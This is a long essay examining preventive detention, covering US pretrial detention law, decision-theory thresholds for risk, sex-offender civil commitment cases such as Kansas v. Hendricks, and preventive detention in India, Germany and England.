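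Douglas and colleagues would therefore choose different tools for parole decisions and for detention after a sentence ends. Such detention goes beyond what the offence deserves, so they would accept a less accurate tool if it produced very few false positives. A prisoner refused parole still serves no more than a proportionate sentence, so avoiding the release of someone dangerous may matter more at that stage. Norval Morris reasoned similarly when he let forecasts influence a sentence within the limits of desert.

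Screening also fails to identify many harmless people as low risk. Among 1,000 people like those in the 2012 review, 320 would become violent. The tools would rate about 270 of the 1,000 as low risk, and about 26 of those would be violent. Of the 730 who did not get a low rating, about 435 would be harmless. A parole board that treated everyone without a low rating as dangerous would be wrong about most of them.

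## How likely the harm must be: detention before trial or without one

Judges have to decide whether to detain people based on forecasts as weak as these. Even when we know how often a forecast is right, someone must still choose how often it has to be right to justify detention. US courts make this choice constantly before trial, usually without stating it.

### United States v. Salerno

The Bail Reform Act of 1984 requires clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would keep other people safe before a judge can detain a defendant as dangerous. Its test case involved Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro, whom prosecutors described as the boss and a captain of the Genovese crime family. At the detention hearing in 1986, prosecutors relied largely on wiretaps and said that two witnesses would link Salerno personally to two murder conspiracies. Cafaro called the recordings "tough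 talk". The trial court held both men, reasoning that the family's ordinary business, which included beatings and murder, would continue after the arrests. An appeals court reversed, saying that a judge may hold someone who would flee or threaten witnesses, since otherwise there might be no trial, but not someone who might commit an unrelated crime.

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act by six votes to three. The state may not punish people before trial, so Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, first had to explain why this detention was regulation rather than punishment. He wrote that, unless Congress meant to punish, a restriction is regulation if it serves some other legitimate purpose and is not excessive for that purpose. Congress had wanted to prevent crimes by people on bail. The majority did not think detention excessive for that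 purpose, because it applied only to serious charges, the hearing was prompt, the law limited the wait for trial, and jails had to keep detainees apart from convicts where practicable.

The majority then weighed safety against liberty. The government could already detain several groups without first convicting them: enemy nationals in wartime, some foreigners awaiting deportation, dangerous people with a mental illness, juveniles awaiting trial and adults who might flee. Rehnquist concluded that it could also detain a defendant who posed "an identified and articulable threat". He relied heavily on the hearing's safeguards. The defendant may have a lawyer, testify and cross-examine witnesses. The judge must give written reasons, and a higher court can review the decision immediately.

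The ruling is narrower than is often assumed. Salerno and Cafaro had challenged the Act as a whole, so they had to show that no detention under it could be valid. The majority only had to find the procedures adequate for "at least some" defendants. It did not decide at what point a long wait in jail would stop being regulation and become punishment.

Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the majority's reasoning would let Congress avoid the ban on punishment before trial by calling a measure regulation. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the violent crime and that much of it happens at night, and then imposing a dusk-to-dawn curfew on everyone without a job. The curfew would be lawful on that reasoning because its purpose would be safety. The majority never explained how much risk justifies how much restriction, and it would have needed to do so to argue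 that such a curfew is excessive.

Marshall's better argument concerns a defendant whom a judge detains as dangerous and a jury then acquits. The state must release him even though he may be as dangerous as before, and Marshall pointed out that he was just as innocent before the verdict. Justice Stevens, who dissented separately, agreed that a pending charge should carry no weight in judging danger. He was willing to allow brief detention of someone who was virtually certain to kill, whether or not that person faced a charge. Marshall also noted that the government had insisted Cafaro was too dangerous to release, then consented to his release on a bond once he agreed to work as an informant.

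### Being sure of an unstated probability

The clear-and-convincing standard sets how sure a judge must be, but not how probable a crime must be before release stops being reasonably safe. Two judges could both be certain that a defendant has a 10 per cent chance of committing a violent crime before trial, yet one could release him and the other detain him without either misapplying the standard.

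State law is no more exact. Mayson, in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), counts nineteen state constitutional provisions that authorise preventive detention. Six require a risk of violence, ten refer to something vaguer such as "danger" or "safety", and three set no threshold of harm. In November 2025 Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires judges to deny bail for certain violent and sexual felonies if prosecutors prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that bail would not reasonably ensure other people's safety. The amendment does not give a percentage for how likely the harm must be. A few months earlier President Trump had ordered officials to identify places that had largely abolished cash bail, and federal money those places might lose. Under cash bail a judge does not have to consider probabilities, since a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail whatever his risk.

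Judges disagree widely when they set the threshold themselves. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) reports that researchers once asked judges what chance of violence would justify a short civil commitment, and the answers ranged from 1 to 56 per cent.

Even if a legislature set a numerical threshold for risk, courts would have to decide what it means to be sure of a probability. Jellema describes two proposals. John Monahan and David Wexler would require the court to be sure that the person belongs to a certain risk group, for example that he is twenty-two and has three convictions. Fredrick Vars would require the court to be confident that the person's true risk is above the threshold. Because every tool has a margin of error, its estimate would have to exceed the threshold by some distance. For one tool, Vars calculated that a court could be 90 per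 cent confident of a risk above 50 per cent only if the tool predicted at least 65 per cent.

Slobogin instead multiplies the two figures, so that proving a 51 per cent risk with 90 per cent certainty would require a group in which only about 45 per cent offend. Vars's method seems better, because requiring more certainty should not lower the risk the state must prove below 51 per cent. Slobogin is more persuasive when he calls the two-level standard a possible "sleight of hand". "Beyond a reasonable doubt" sounds like proof that the person will offend, but it may mean only that the court is very sure of a modest risk.

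### Deriving a threshold

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a way to set the missing number. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit the crime if released. Count a wrongful release as a loss of 1 and a wrongful detention as a loss of k. If the judge releases him, the expected loss is p, because release is a mistake only if he would offend. If the judge holds him, the expected loss is k(1 − p). Holding him is the better choice when

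k(1 − p) < p

which rearranges to

p > k / (1 + k)

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this formula to criminal trials in 1967. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, k is 10 and the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If a wrongful detention is only a quarter as bad as a wrongful release, k is 1/4 and the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent. A court applying that threshold might hold four harmless people for every dangerous one.

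The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the values a decision implies. In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, about 12 per cent of the tool's flags for violence were correct. A court that detained everyone flagged would be treating a wrongful release as more than seven times as bad as a wrongful detention. Some people would accept that ratio if the violence predicted were murder, but few would accept it for a punch.

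Nobody has found a value of k that most people share. Jellema describes a survey about the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals, in which former patients and psychiatrists compared restraining someone needlessly with failing to restrain someone who needed it. The typical former patient thought one needless restraint as bad as 141 failures. The typical psychiatrist thought one failure as bad as seven needless restraints. Monahan, writing about emergency commitment, suggested that it might be better for ten harmless people to spend three days in hospital than for one dangerous person to go free and kill someone in that time. The formula turns these opinions into very different thresholds:

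| Comparison | k | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Former patients on needless restraint | 141 | 99% |
| Blackstone's ratio for trials | 10 | 91% |
| Both mistakes equally bad | 1 | 50% |
| Wrongful release four times as bad | 1/4 | 20% |
| Psychiatrists on needless restraint | 1/7 | 12.5% |
| Monahan on three days in hospital against a killing | 1/10 | 9% |

Some of this spread reflects real differences between the cases. Three days in hospital is a small loss compared with a death, but two years in an institution may be a larger loss than a minor assault. A single percentage for every kind of detention would therefore be a mistake, but a flexible word such as "likely" would let each judge apply their own unstated value of k. Jellema suggests either several numerical standards for different cases or a list of factors that judges must weigh.

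Developers of risk tools may decide how likely the harm must be without saying so. When they label a group "high risk", they decide how much risk is too much, and courts usually follow the label. British police have used a tool called HART, whose designers chose to treat underestimates of risk as worse than overestimates. That value judgement may be reasonable, but a judge who sees only the label cannot tell that anyone has made it.

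### The cost of holding the right person

Kaplan's formula assumes that a correct decision does no harm. This is partly defensible in a criminal trial, because a guilty person deserves the punishment. But a defendant awaiting trial has not been convicted, so his detention can't be justified as deserved punishment. Even if he would have committed the predicted crime, he loses his liberty, and perhaps his job, for other people's benefit.

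Let c be the loss from correctly holding a dangerous person. The expected loss from detention becomes cp + k(1 − p), and the threshold becomes

p > k / (1 + k − c)

as long as c is less than 1. If k and c are both 1/4, the threshold rises from 20 to 25 per cent. If c is 1 or more, detention does at least as much harm as the crime it prevents, so the court should not hold even someone who is certain to offend.

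Jellema applies a formula of this kind to an imaginary law that commits repeat violent offenders for up to two years. He first assumes that a wrongful release is ten times as bad as a wrongful commitment and gets a threshold of about 10 per cent, which he finds far too low. He then revises the values so that a wrongful commitment is 0.7 times as bad as a wrongful release, and a correct commitment is half as bad as a wrongful one. This raises the threshold to about 52 per cent, which he thinks reasonable. Philosophers call this back-and-forth between principles and judgements reflective equilibrium. Anyone who uses it to choose a threshold has to state the assumptions behind their choice. But Jellema changed the values because he disliked the threshold they produced, and someone who was content with 10 per cent would have had no reason to change them.

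### A day in jail against a burglary

Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), try to measure the losses directly. They reason from *Salerno*'s premises. If detention is justified when safety outweighs liberty, it must prevent more harm than it causes. If detention is not punishment, the judge may not discount the defendant's suffering on the ground that he is probably guilty.

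The researchers surveyed people about whether they would rather endure time in jail or a crime. Stevenson explains the procedure in an episode of UVA Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7). Respondents first listed what would be hard about each experience. They then faced a series of choices, such as a month in jail or a burglary, and the jail term changed according to their answers. At the end they stated how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. The researchers asked respondents to imagine both experiences happening to themselves because they expected people to care less about a stranger in jail.

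The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. The answers varied little by race, sex, class, or experience of jail or crime.

Stevenson and Mayson assume that holding a dangerous person does as much harm as holding a harmless one, so c equals k and the threshold is k. If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, k is 1, and a judge would have to be certain of an assault to justify the month. No tool comes close to that certainty. In one study of COMPAS, defendants in the highest risk group had a 2.5 per cent chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to hold forty of them for a month to prevent one such offence. Shorter detention helps mainly when the danger is concentrated in a few days, as it might be after a violent quarrel at home. Otherwise, the chance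 of preventing a crime shrinks along with the time in jail.

Stevenson and Mayson conclude that detention to prevent crime should be rare, although almost 500,000 people are in US jails awaiting trial on any given day. The survey supports their conclusion for the typical high-risk defendant, but it covers only burglary, robbery and serious assault. Someone who would accept a beating to avoid a month in jail would presumably not accept being killed, so we can't use the survey to set a threshold for a credible threat of murder. Rearrests also undercount violence, and a judge may have much stronger evidence than a tool's score, as in *Salerno*, where prosecutors had wiretaps.

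In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, Stevenson and Mayson, writing with Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, accept that people may imagine jail or crime inaccurately, and that the method leaves out harm to families and neighbourhoods. Bambauer and Roth had used the same method to study prison sentences. Unlike Stevenson and Mayson, they found that women were clearly more willing than men to suffer an attack rather than imprisonment. So the exact exchange rates are uncertain, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of about forty to justify holding people for a month on a 2.5 per cent risk of an assault.

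### What happens to people after detention

The survey measures how bad jail seems, not how it affects people later. Comparing detained and released defendants would not show those effects either, because judges detain the people they expect to do worse. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) avoided this problem by comparing the later court and tax records of similar defendants in Philadelphia and Miami whose cases were assigned near-randomly to strict or lenient bail judges. Kleinberg and his colleagues also used near-random assignment to judges.

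Detention made conviction more likely, mainly because more people pleaded guilty. It reduced formal employment and the receipt of benefits tied to work and tax. It had no net effect on future crime. An earlier version of the study, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016), reported that detention reduced missed court dates and crime before trial. If detention prevents some crimes while it lasts but does not change the total, the people detained presumably commit more crimes afterwards than they otherwise would have. The threshold formula then overstates the benefit of detention, since it includes the crimes prevented but not the additional crimes after release.

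These estimates describe what Dobbie and Yang (2021) call "marginal" defendants, whom a strict judge would hold and a lenient judge would release. They do not cover people like Salerno, whom almost any judge would have held. The estimates are still useful for setting a threshold, because marginal defendants are the people whose detention depends on where it is set.

The finding about guilty pleas may be the most serious. A defendant who faces a minor charge may get home sooner by pleading guilty than by waiting in jail to prove his innocence. Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2016) studied this problem in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, using hundreds of thousands of minor cases from Harris County, Texas. Mayson lists their work among five studies that were designed to separate cause from correlation and found that detention makes conviction more likely. On this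 evidence, detention also helps determine who is punished, although the majority in *Salerno* treated detention as separate from punishment.

Crimbrary's *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (2021), a summary of Dobbie and Yang's later work, puts the financial losses at almost $30,000 for each person detained. Across counties, a rise of ten percentage points in the detention rate was associated with a rise of 1.05 to 1.41 points in the poverty rate and a fall of 1.15 to 2.06 points in the employment rate. The county figures are weaker evidence, because a failing local economy could raise both poverty and detention.

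*Evidence that a single day in jail causes immediate and long-lasting harms* (2024), a review by the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass imprisonment, reports that detention makes both crime and missed court dates more likely from the first day. This conflicts with the 2016 results, in which detention reduced missed court dates. Studies that simply compare short stays with long ones may exaggerate the harm, because judges hold riskier people for longer. Comparing strict judges with lenient ones avoids this problem.

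### Whether a charge should lower the threshold

Mayson asks readers to imagine a state that runs a risk tool, based on official records, at the office where people renew their driving licences. The state jails any visitor with at least a 16 per cent chance of arrest in the next six months. She expects people to object, yet 16 per cent is the rearrest rate of defendants whom a Florida pretrial tool classed as high risk. She argues that a risk too low to justify jailing the visitor is also too low to justify jailing the defendant, and calls this the parity principle. The principle does not apply to detention that stops a defendant from fleeing or threatening witnesses, since only people facing trial pose those risks.

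Mayson accepts that a criminal charge can be good evidence that a defendant is dangerous, but the estimate of his risk already includes that evidence. The charge would have to matter in some other way to justify a lower threshold for detaining him than for detaining someone who hasn't been charged.

Probable guilt might matter morally. Ferzan and Walen think people can forfeit some of their protection, and perhaps a defendant who probably committed a serious crime has done so. Mayson answers that the state would then be detaining him for his guilt before proving it. Fewer than 70 per cent of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction. She relies on *In re Winship* (1970), in which the Supreme Court required proof beyond a reasonable doubt before a court could declare a juvenile guilty of a crime. She concedes that *Winship* concerned final verdicts and may not extend to a short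 detention before trial. Even so, anyone who relies on probable guilt has to say which crimes count, how strong the proof must be and how much detention it permits. Walen's own theory avoids this difficulty by requiring a conviction first.

Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan instead argue that if the state releases a defendant and he attacks someone, it shares responsibility for the attack because it already had him in custody. Mayson compares the defendant with a nurse who leaves quarantine and commits an assault a week later. Nobody would blame the state for releasing the nurse, because it had no right to keep her. Having the defendant in custody doesn't show that the state has a right to keep him, which is the question at issue.

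Finally, a defendant is cheaper to detain, since the police have already found and arrested him. Mayson uses published estimates of the costs of crime and detention to calculate that detaining someone to prevent an aggravated assault would be worth the cost at a risk of 33.64 per cent for defendants and 34.39 per cent for everyone else. The estimates are rough, and the one for detention probably undervalues freedom, but the two figures differ by only 0.75 percentage points. The extra guilty pleas also count against this cost advantage, because only defendants can suffer that harm.

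Parity is a persuasive argument against having two thresholds, but it does not settle where the single threshold should be. Mayson suggests that serious restraint needs at least a substantial risk of serious violent crime within six months, but she does not decide whether "substantial" means 5, 30 or 60 per cent. Someone who agrees with Morse that the state may never detain a responsible person merely as dangerous would have to conclude that this kind of pretrial detention should end. Mayson, by contrast, thinks that a high enough risk could justify restraining even people who face no charge, and she points out that US law already restrains some of them.

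### Detention without a charge in India

A country can also satisfy the parity principle by giving everyone less protection. India's constitution permits preventive detention without a charge, and states including Gujarat and Maharashtra have laws for holding a "dangerous person", broadly someone who habitually commits violent, property or weapons offences. An official can order detention if satisfied that it is necessary to stop the person from disturbing public order. Detention can last up to a year, but an advisory board must approve any period longer than three months. The detainee has no constitutional right to a lawyer at the board's hearing.

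Most of the safeguards Rehnquist relied on are missing. The official does not have to convince a judge beforehand, let alone by clear and convincing evidence, and no trial date limits the detention. Indian courts can quash an order afterwards, and they were still reviewing such orders in 2026. They generally ask whether the official had relevant material, gave the detainee the grounds in time and identified a threat to public order rather than ordinary crime. They do not usually make their own estimate of how likely the person is to offend, so they may uphold the detention of a harmless person or quash an order because a document reached the detainee late.

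## Confinement with no fixed end: sex-offender commitment and preventive sentences

Detention before trial ends with the trial, and an Indian detention order lapses within a year. Other laws confine people for safety without a release date, usually after they have served a prison term. A government's claim that it is not punishing these people becomes harder to believe the longer they are held and the more the place resembles a prison. The US Constitution forbids a state to punish someone twice for one crime, or to increase the punishment by a law passed after the crime, but neither ban covers confinement that courts do not regard as punishment.

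### A commitment case from referral to review

Leroy Hendricks was the first person Kansas committed under its 1994 law on sexually violent predators (SVPs). He had molested children on and off for about three decades and had served nearly ten years for taking "indecent liberties" with two thirteen-year-old boys. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinions in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) describe the procedure as it then stood. The prison had to notify the local prosecutor 60 days before the release of a prisoner who might qualify, and the prosecutor had 45 days to decide whether to file a petition. A judge then decided only whether there was probable cause to believe the prisoner was a sexually violent predator. If there was, he was sent to a secure facility for evaluation. He then went to trial, and public funds paid for a lawyer and an expert if he could not afford them.

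At his trial, Hendricks agreed with the state's doctor that he had pedophilia and was not cured. He said that he could not control the urge when he was "stressed out", and that only his death was sure to stop him. The jury unanimously found him a sexually violent predator, and the judge committed him. The court then had to review his case every year, and he could petition for release at any time, even without the support of the official who held him.

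Other states arrange the steps differently. In Minnesota, according to the Minnesota Sex Offender Program's *Frequently asked questions* (2026), the prison department reviews everyone convicted of a sex offence near the end of their sentence and refers some to the county attorney, who decides whether to ask a judge for commitment. California's evaluators see offenders before the probable-cause hearing. Of the more than 19,000 they have examined, they found that about 12 per cent met the criteria, and courts eventually committed about 5 per cent.

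The main weakness of California's system is that a judge's finding of probable cause can keep someone confined for years before trial, even if a jury would have cleared them. Around 2019, people at the state hospital who were still waiting for a commitment trial had waited six years on average, and a quarter of them more than ten. They made up nearly half of the roughly 1,000 people whom the state held under the law. By 2018, the state had released 202 such people unconditionally without ever committing them. People awaiting trial can start treatment, but the law does not let them finish the programme, and they cannot get the supervised release that committed people can apply for.

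### Why the Supreme Court called commitment civil

Hendricks argued that Kansas was punishing him again for crimes for which he had already served his sentence. He lost five to four. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, began with the legislature's description of the law as civil. Kansas had put it in the probate code, and the Court would override the civil label only on "the clearest proof" that the law was punitive in purpose or effect.

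Thomas then argued that commitment served neither of the main aims of punishment, retribution and deterrence. It was not retributive, because the court used past crimes only as evidence of the man's condition and of what he might do next. Kansas could also commit people without a conviction if they had been charged and found unfit for trial or not guilty by reason of insanity. Commitment was not a deterrent, because people who cannot adequately control themselves are unlikely to respond to a threat of confinement. The majority also accepted the lack of an end date, because Kansas had to release Hendricks once he was safe, and a single court order could hold him for a year at most, after which the state had to prove its case again beyond a reasonable doubt.

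The argument about deterrence is hard to reconcile with the prison term, since Kansas had already held Hendricks responsible for the same conduct and imprisoned him for it. Corrado's rules forbid this combination. Kansas could reply that control is a matter of degree, so a man may have enough to deserve punishment but too little to be left alone with children. That reply is coherent, but it abandons the sharp line between the responsible and the sick that Morse's view depends on.

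The justices disagreed most about treatment. The Kansas Supreme Court had described treatment for sexually violent predators as "all but nonexistent". Thomas answered that if Hendricks was untreatable, the state could still hold him, as it could quarantine someone with an incurable contagious disease. If Hendricks was treatable, he added, treatment needed only to be a secondary aim. On this reasoning, Kansas could hold him whether or not he was treatable, so the promise of treatment does very little to distinguish the law from a longer prison term.

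Justice Breyer, in dissent, accepted that Kansas could classify Hendricks as mentally ill and dangerous. But he objected that the state's law delayed treatment until the prison term was over, and then provided inadequate treatment, even though Kansas conceded that pedophilia could be treated. He reasoned that a legislature that mainly wanted to cure people would have started treating them in prison, when success might have made further confinement unnecessary. He also pointed to testimony that Hendricks was living in the psychiatric wing of a prison hospital, where staff treated committed people and ordinary prisoners in the same way.

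This problem had come up before, in *Allen v. Illinois* (1986), which both sides relied on. In that case the Supreme Court accepted as civil an Illinois law under which a man was sent to a psychiatric unit inside a maximum-security prison. *Civil Commitment to Prison* (2018) recounts his argument that the conditions amounted to criminal punishment.

Justice Kennedy, who cast the fifth vote, warned that the practical effect might be confinement for life, because professionals would hesitate to say that a person with pedophilia was no longer dangerous. He also worried that states would use commitment to make up for a plea bargain that had turned out too lenient. If commitment became a means of retribution, he wrote, or if "mental abnormality" proved too imprecise a category, the Court's precedents would not support it.

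### Whether "mental abnormality" means anything

The Kansas law defined a mental abnormality as a condition affecting a person's emotions or will that "predisposes" him to sexually violent offences, to a degree that makes him a menace to others. The term came from the legislature rather than psychiatry. Thomas saw no problem with this because legal definitions of insanity also differ from medical ones.

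Critics say the definition is circular. A man's sexual offences are the evidence that he has the condition, the condition is whatever disposes him to commit them, and the court then cites the condition to show that he will commit more. The diagnosis seems to support the prediction, but it is itself drawn from his record. By the same reasoning, a court could say that any persistent burglar has a condition predisposing him to burgle.

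How damaging this is depends on the diagnosis. Psychiatrists diagnose pedophilia partly from lasting sexual urges, which some people have and never act on. Hendricks described his urges at length, which provided evidence beyond the list of his crimes. But a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder rests largely on a history of breaking rules and disregarding other people, which is close to what a court would look at anyway to predict reoffending.

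*Kansas v. Crane* (2002) was a harder case. Michael Crane had exposed himself to a tanning salon attendant and, half an hour later, to a video shop clerk, whom he grabbed by the neck and threatened to rape. Psychologists diagnosed him with exhibitionism and antisocial personality disorder, but the state's own experts agreed that his disorder did not leave him unable to control his behaviour. The Kansas Supreme Court read *Hendricks* to require such an inability and overturned his commitment.

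The US Supreme Court rejected that reading by seven votes to two, but also rejected the state's claim that no finding about control was necessary. Breyer, now writing for the majority, held that a state must prove "serious difficulty in controlling behavior". This difficulty, together with the diagnosis and its severity, had to distinguish the person from "the dangerous but typical recidivist". He cited research suggesting that 40 to 60 per cent of male prisoners could be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder. If that diagnosis and a prediction of dangerousness were enough, states could commit a large part of the prison population.

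Justice Scalia asked how a judge should instruct the jury, and whether jurors should commit Crane only if they found him "42% unable to control his penchant for sexual violence." He also thought control was the wrong test, since a man with perfect self-control who believes that every woman he meets is inviting his advances is plainly dangerous. He read *Hendricks* to mean that an abnormality that makes sexual violence likely already establishes difficulty of control. That would make the reasoning fully circular, because the prediction of violence would also prove the difficulty of control, and nobody would have to examine control separately.

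Breyer's test requires proof that a person has serious difficulty controlling his behaviour, but no one has a good way to measure that. The American Psychiatric Association's statement on the insanity defence, which his opinion cites on another point, compares the line between an irresistible impulse and one that a person merely did not resist to the line between twilight and dusk. A repeat offender's record is consistent with either kind of impulse. States did not expect the ruling to change much. A spokeswoman for California's attorney general told the Los Angeles Times that the state's existing definition "pretty much meets the test". *Normative Versus Consequential Ethics in Sexually Violent Predator Laws* (Sreenivasan, Frances and Weinberger, 2010) reports that the Association has opposed the statutes altogether because it considers them an abuse of both civil rights and psychiatry.

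In 1939 Minnesota's supreme court set a stricter rule, limiting commitment to people with an "utter lack of power" to control their sexual impulses. *Sex Offense Civil Commitment* (2024), a report by the Sex Offense Litigation and Policy Resource Center that calls for the repeal of Minnesota's law, describes how the court reversed a notorious offender's commitment in 1994 because the state had not proved an utter lack of control. The governor then called a special session, and in 97 minutes the legislature unanimously passed a second statute without that requirement.

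### What people want from commitment

Kennedy's fear about lenient plea bargains is consistent with later research on public opinion. In *The Function of Punishment in the “Civil” Commitment of Sexually Violent Predators*, Kevin Carlsmith, John Monahan and Alison Evans reported two experiments with 175 students and 200 citizens eligible for jury service. Participants read about a sexual predator whom the state was about to release at the end of his sentence, and said whether they would support committing him. They strongly supported commitment whatever the risk if his sentence had been lenient, but if it had been harsh enough, their answers depended on how likely he was to reoffend.

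People who cared only about safety would instead have ignored the old sentence and focused on the risk. The participants seem to have treated commitment as a second chance to give the man what he deserved. This does not prove that *Hendricks* was wrong, because the Court asked about the legislature's purpose, and the participants were responding to a written scenario, not deciding a real case. But Kansas lets jurors decide these cases, and jurors usually hear about the earlier crimes in detail. If they reason like the participants, some will commit a man because they think ten years was too short a sentence, even though the judgment will record only that he was dangerous.

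### How many people are held, and how few leave

Hoppe, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Civil Commitment of People Convicted of Sex Offenses in the United States*, counted over 6,300 people in state and federal programmes. In the thirteen states with reliable data, the commitment rate among residents aged sixteen or older was 7.72 per 100,000 for black residents and 3.11 per 100,000 for white residents. These rates are based on all residents in that age group rather than on convicted sex offenders, so they cannot show how much of the gap arises at commitment and how much in earlier arrests and convictions.

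Minnesota holds more people per resident in sex-offender commitment than any other state. The Sex Offense Litigation and Policy Resource Center reports that by September 2023, courts had committed 946 people to the state's programme and fully discharged 21, and at least 94 had died while committed. Nearly half of those then detained had been there for more than fifteen years. When the state first defended the law in court, it said a model patient would need less than three years.

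Discharges have since become more common. The Minnesota Sex Offender Program's *Client Statistics* (2026) lists 52 full discharges by 7 October 2026, and more than half of them may have come in the last three years. Another 74 people were living in the community on provisional discharge. The programme still held 758 people, of whom 138 were over sixty-five and the oldest was ninety-two. Deaths have also continued. *MSOP Fact Sheet* (2025), published by the EndMSOP Coalition, which campaigns against the programme, gives a total of at least 105 by February 2025, based on reports from the people inside.

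The dangerousness of Minnesota's offenders does not easily explain these numbers. In 2003 the governor ordered officials to ensure that nobody left the programme unless the law or a court required it. Later that year, a man recently released from prison killed a young woman named Dru Sjodin. The prison department had rated him high-risk but had not sought his commitment. It then searched its files and referred 236 people for commitment, eighteen times as many as the year before. Minnesota committed fewer than ten people in 2001 and more than eighty in 2007, under the same legal standard. These events closely match von Hirsch's 1972 prediction that every crime by a released prisoner would become a reason to confine more people.

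Some other states with such laws release people sooner. Eric Janus, a law professor who directs the centre behind the 2024 report, writes in *Since 2012, Minnesota has spent $1.3 billion on an illusion of safety* (2026) that Wisconsin has fully discharged nearly 400 people since 1994 and has about 150 left in its secure facility. He attributes much of the difference to procedure. Most states must assess each detainee every year, but Minnesota does not have to, so a detainee there usually has to start the process himself, and a petition now takes about three years. Some people committed under these laws therefore do not get the annual review that reassured the majority in *Hendricks*.

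A federal judge ruled Minnesota's programme unconstitutional in 2015, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2017. Between the two decisions, Prison Legal News reports, a state panel ordered the programme's first unconditional release. The order freed Eric Terhaar, a twenty-six-year-old who had spent six years in the programme for sexual acts he committed between the ages of ten and fourteen.

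Commitment is also expensive. Minnesota will spend $124 million this year on about 750 people, or about $165,000 each. Around 2019, California spent about $205,000 a year on each person in hospital, plus $18 million a year on evaluations. Supervising someone after release cost even more, about $310,000 a year if he had a fixed address and far more if he had none, because few landlords or towns will accept him. So the state can't count on gradual release to save money in the short run.

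### Germany builds a different kind of detention

European judges have been more willing to examine whether preventive detention is a punishment, whatever the law calls it. In 1986 a German court sentenced a man known as M. to five years in prison for attempted murder and robbery, with preventive detention to follow. At the time, German law limited a first period of preventive detention to ten years. Parliament removed the limit in 1998, including for people already detained, so M. stayed locked up when his ten years ended in 2001. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the change in 2004 on much the same ground as *Hendricks*, that preventive detention is not a punishment.

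The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *M. v. Germany* (2009). It held that the label in national law did not settle whether the detention was a penalty, and it looked at the conditions in which M. was held. He was in a wing of an ordinary prison, with small privileges such as wearing his own clothes, and the state offered little therapy aimed at making him safe to release. Criminal courts had ordered the detention because of a crime, and it could now last for life. The Court concluded that the detention was a penalty and that Germany had broken the ban on retroactive punishment by extending it after the crime. It also found a breach of the right to liberty, because the 1986 judgment could have authorised only ten years of detention at the time and so could not justify holding M. for longer.

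In 2011 the Federal Constitutional Court went further than Strasbourg had required. It declared all of Germany's rules on preventive detention unconstitutional and gave parliament two years to replace them. The court reasoned that detainees have already served the punishment they deserve, so their lives must differ clearly from those of prisoners. German lawyers call this the distance requirement. The state must hold detainees in separate buildings, offer them intensive individual therapy, start that therapy during the prison sentence so that detention may prove unnecessary, and have a court review each case at least once a year. Breyer had faulted Kansas for failing to start treatment early. Where the law had imposed or extended detention after the crime, the German court allowed it only for people with a mental disorder who posed a high risk of committing the gravest violent or sexual offences.

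*Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018) tested the new system. At nineteen, Ilnseher had killed a woman who was out jogging, and a court sentenced him to ten years under the law for young offenders. Germany did not pass a law allowing preventive detention after such a sentence until 2008, when his was ending. Judged only by the dates, his complaint looks stronger than M.'s, because no court could have ordered preventive detention for him when he committed the crime. But by the period at issue he was living in a purpose-built centre, where staff offered him therapy for the sexual sadism that made him dangerous. The Strasbourg judges ruled against him, holding that he was there as a mental patient and that the need to treat his disorder had changed the nature of the detention so much that it was no longer a penalty.

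One can object that moving a man to a better building does not stop his detention from being a punishment. He was no freer to leave, and his detention depended on a finding of disorder as much as the one in *Hendricks* did, with some of the same doubts about what that finding proves. The European approach still makes a practical difference. In the United States, a detainee needs the clearest proof to overcome the legislature's classification of the detention as civil, and poor treatment may not be enough. Germany must keep providing the therapy and the separate conditions, because without them the detention becomes a penalty again.

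### England's sentence for public protection

England and Wales made preventive confinement part of the criminal sentence. From 2005, courts could impose imprisonment for public protection (IPP) on people convicted of any of a long list of violent and sexual offences, if the court judged that they posed a significant risk of serious harm. The judge set a minimum term based on what the crime deserved, which was sometimes less than two years. The prisoner then stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that his confinement was no longer necessary to protect the public. IPP was openly a criminal sentence rather than a hospital order, but once the minimum term was over, the only reason for holding the prisoner was his risk. It therefore mixed punishment and prevention in the way Robinson criticises.

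Courts used the IPP sentence far more than ministers had expected, partly because the original law required judges to presume that many repeat offenders were dangerous. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026) shows 24 never-released IPP prisoners in June 2005, 5,240 in June 2009 and 6,078 in June 2012. Parliament abolished the sentence for new cases at the end of 2012 but left existing prisoners under it. In 2022 a parliamentary committee recommended resentencing all of them, and the government refused. On 30 September 2026, 832 IPP prisoners had still never been released.

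That figure leaves out people whom the state has released and then recalled. On 31 March 2026 there were 2,329 IPP prisoners, of whom 1,433 were back in prison after a recall, according to the prisons minister's figures quoted by Beyond the Vote (2026). Probation officers can recall people for breaking the conditions of their release, such as where they must live, even if they have committed no new crime. Some people serving these sentences have been moved to secure hospitals. The Prisoners' Advice Service reports that 233 were there on the last day of 2024, slightly fewer than the 264 a decade earlier.

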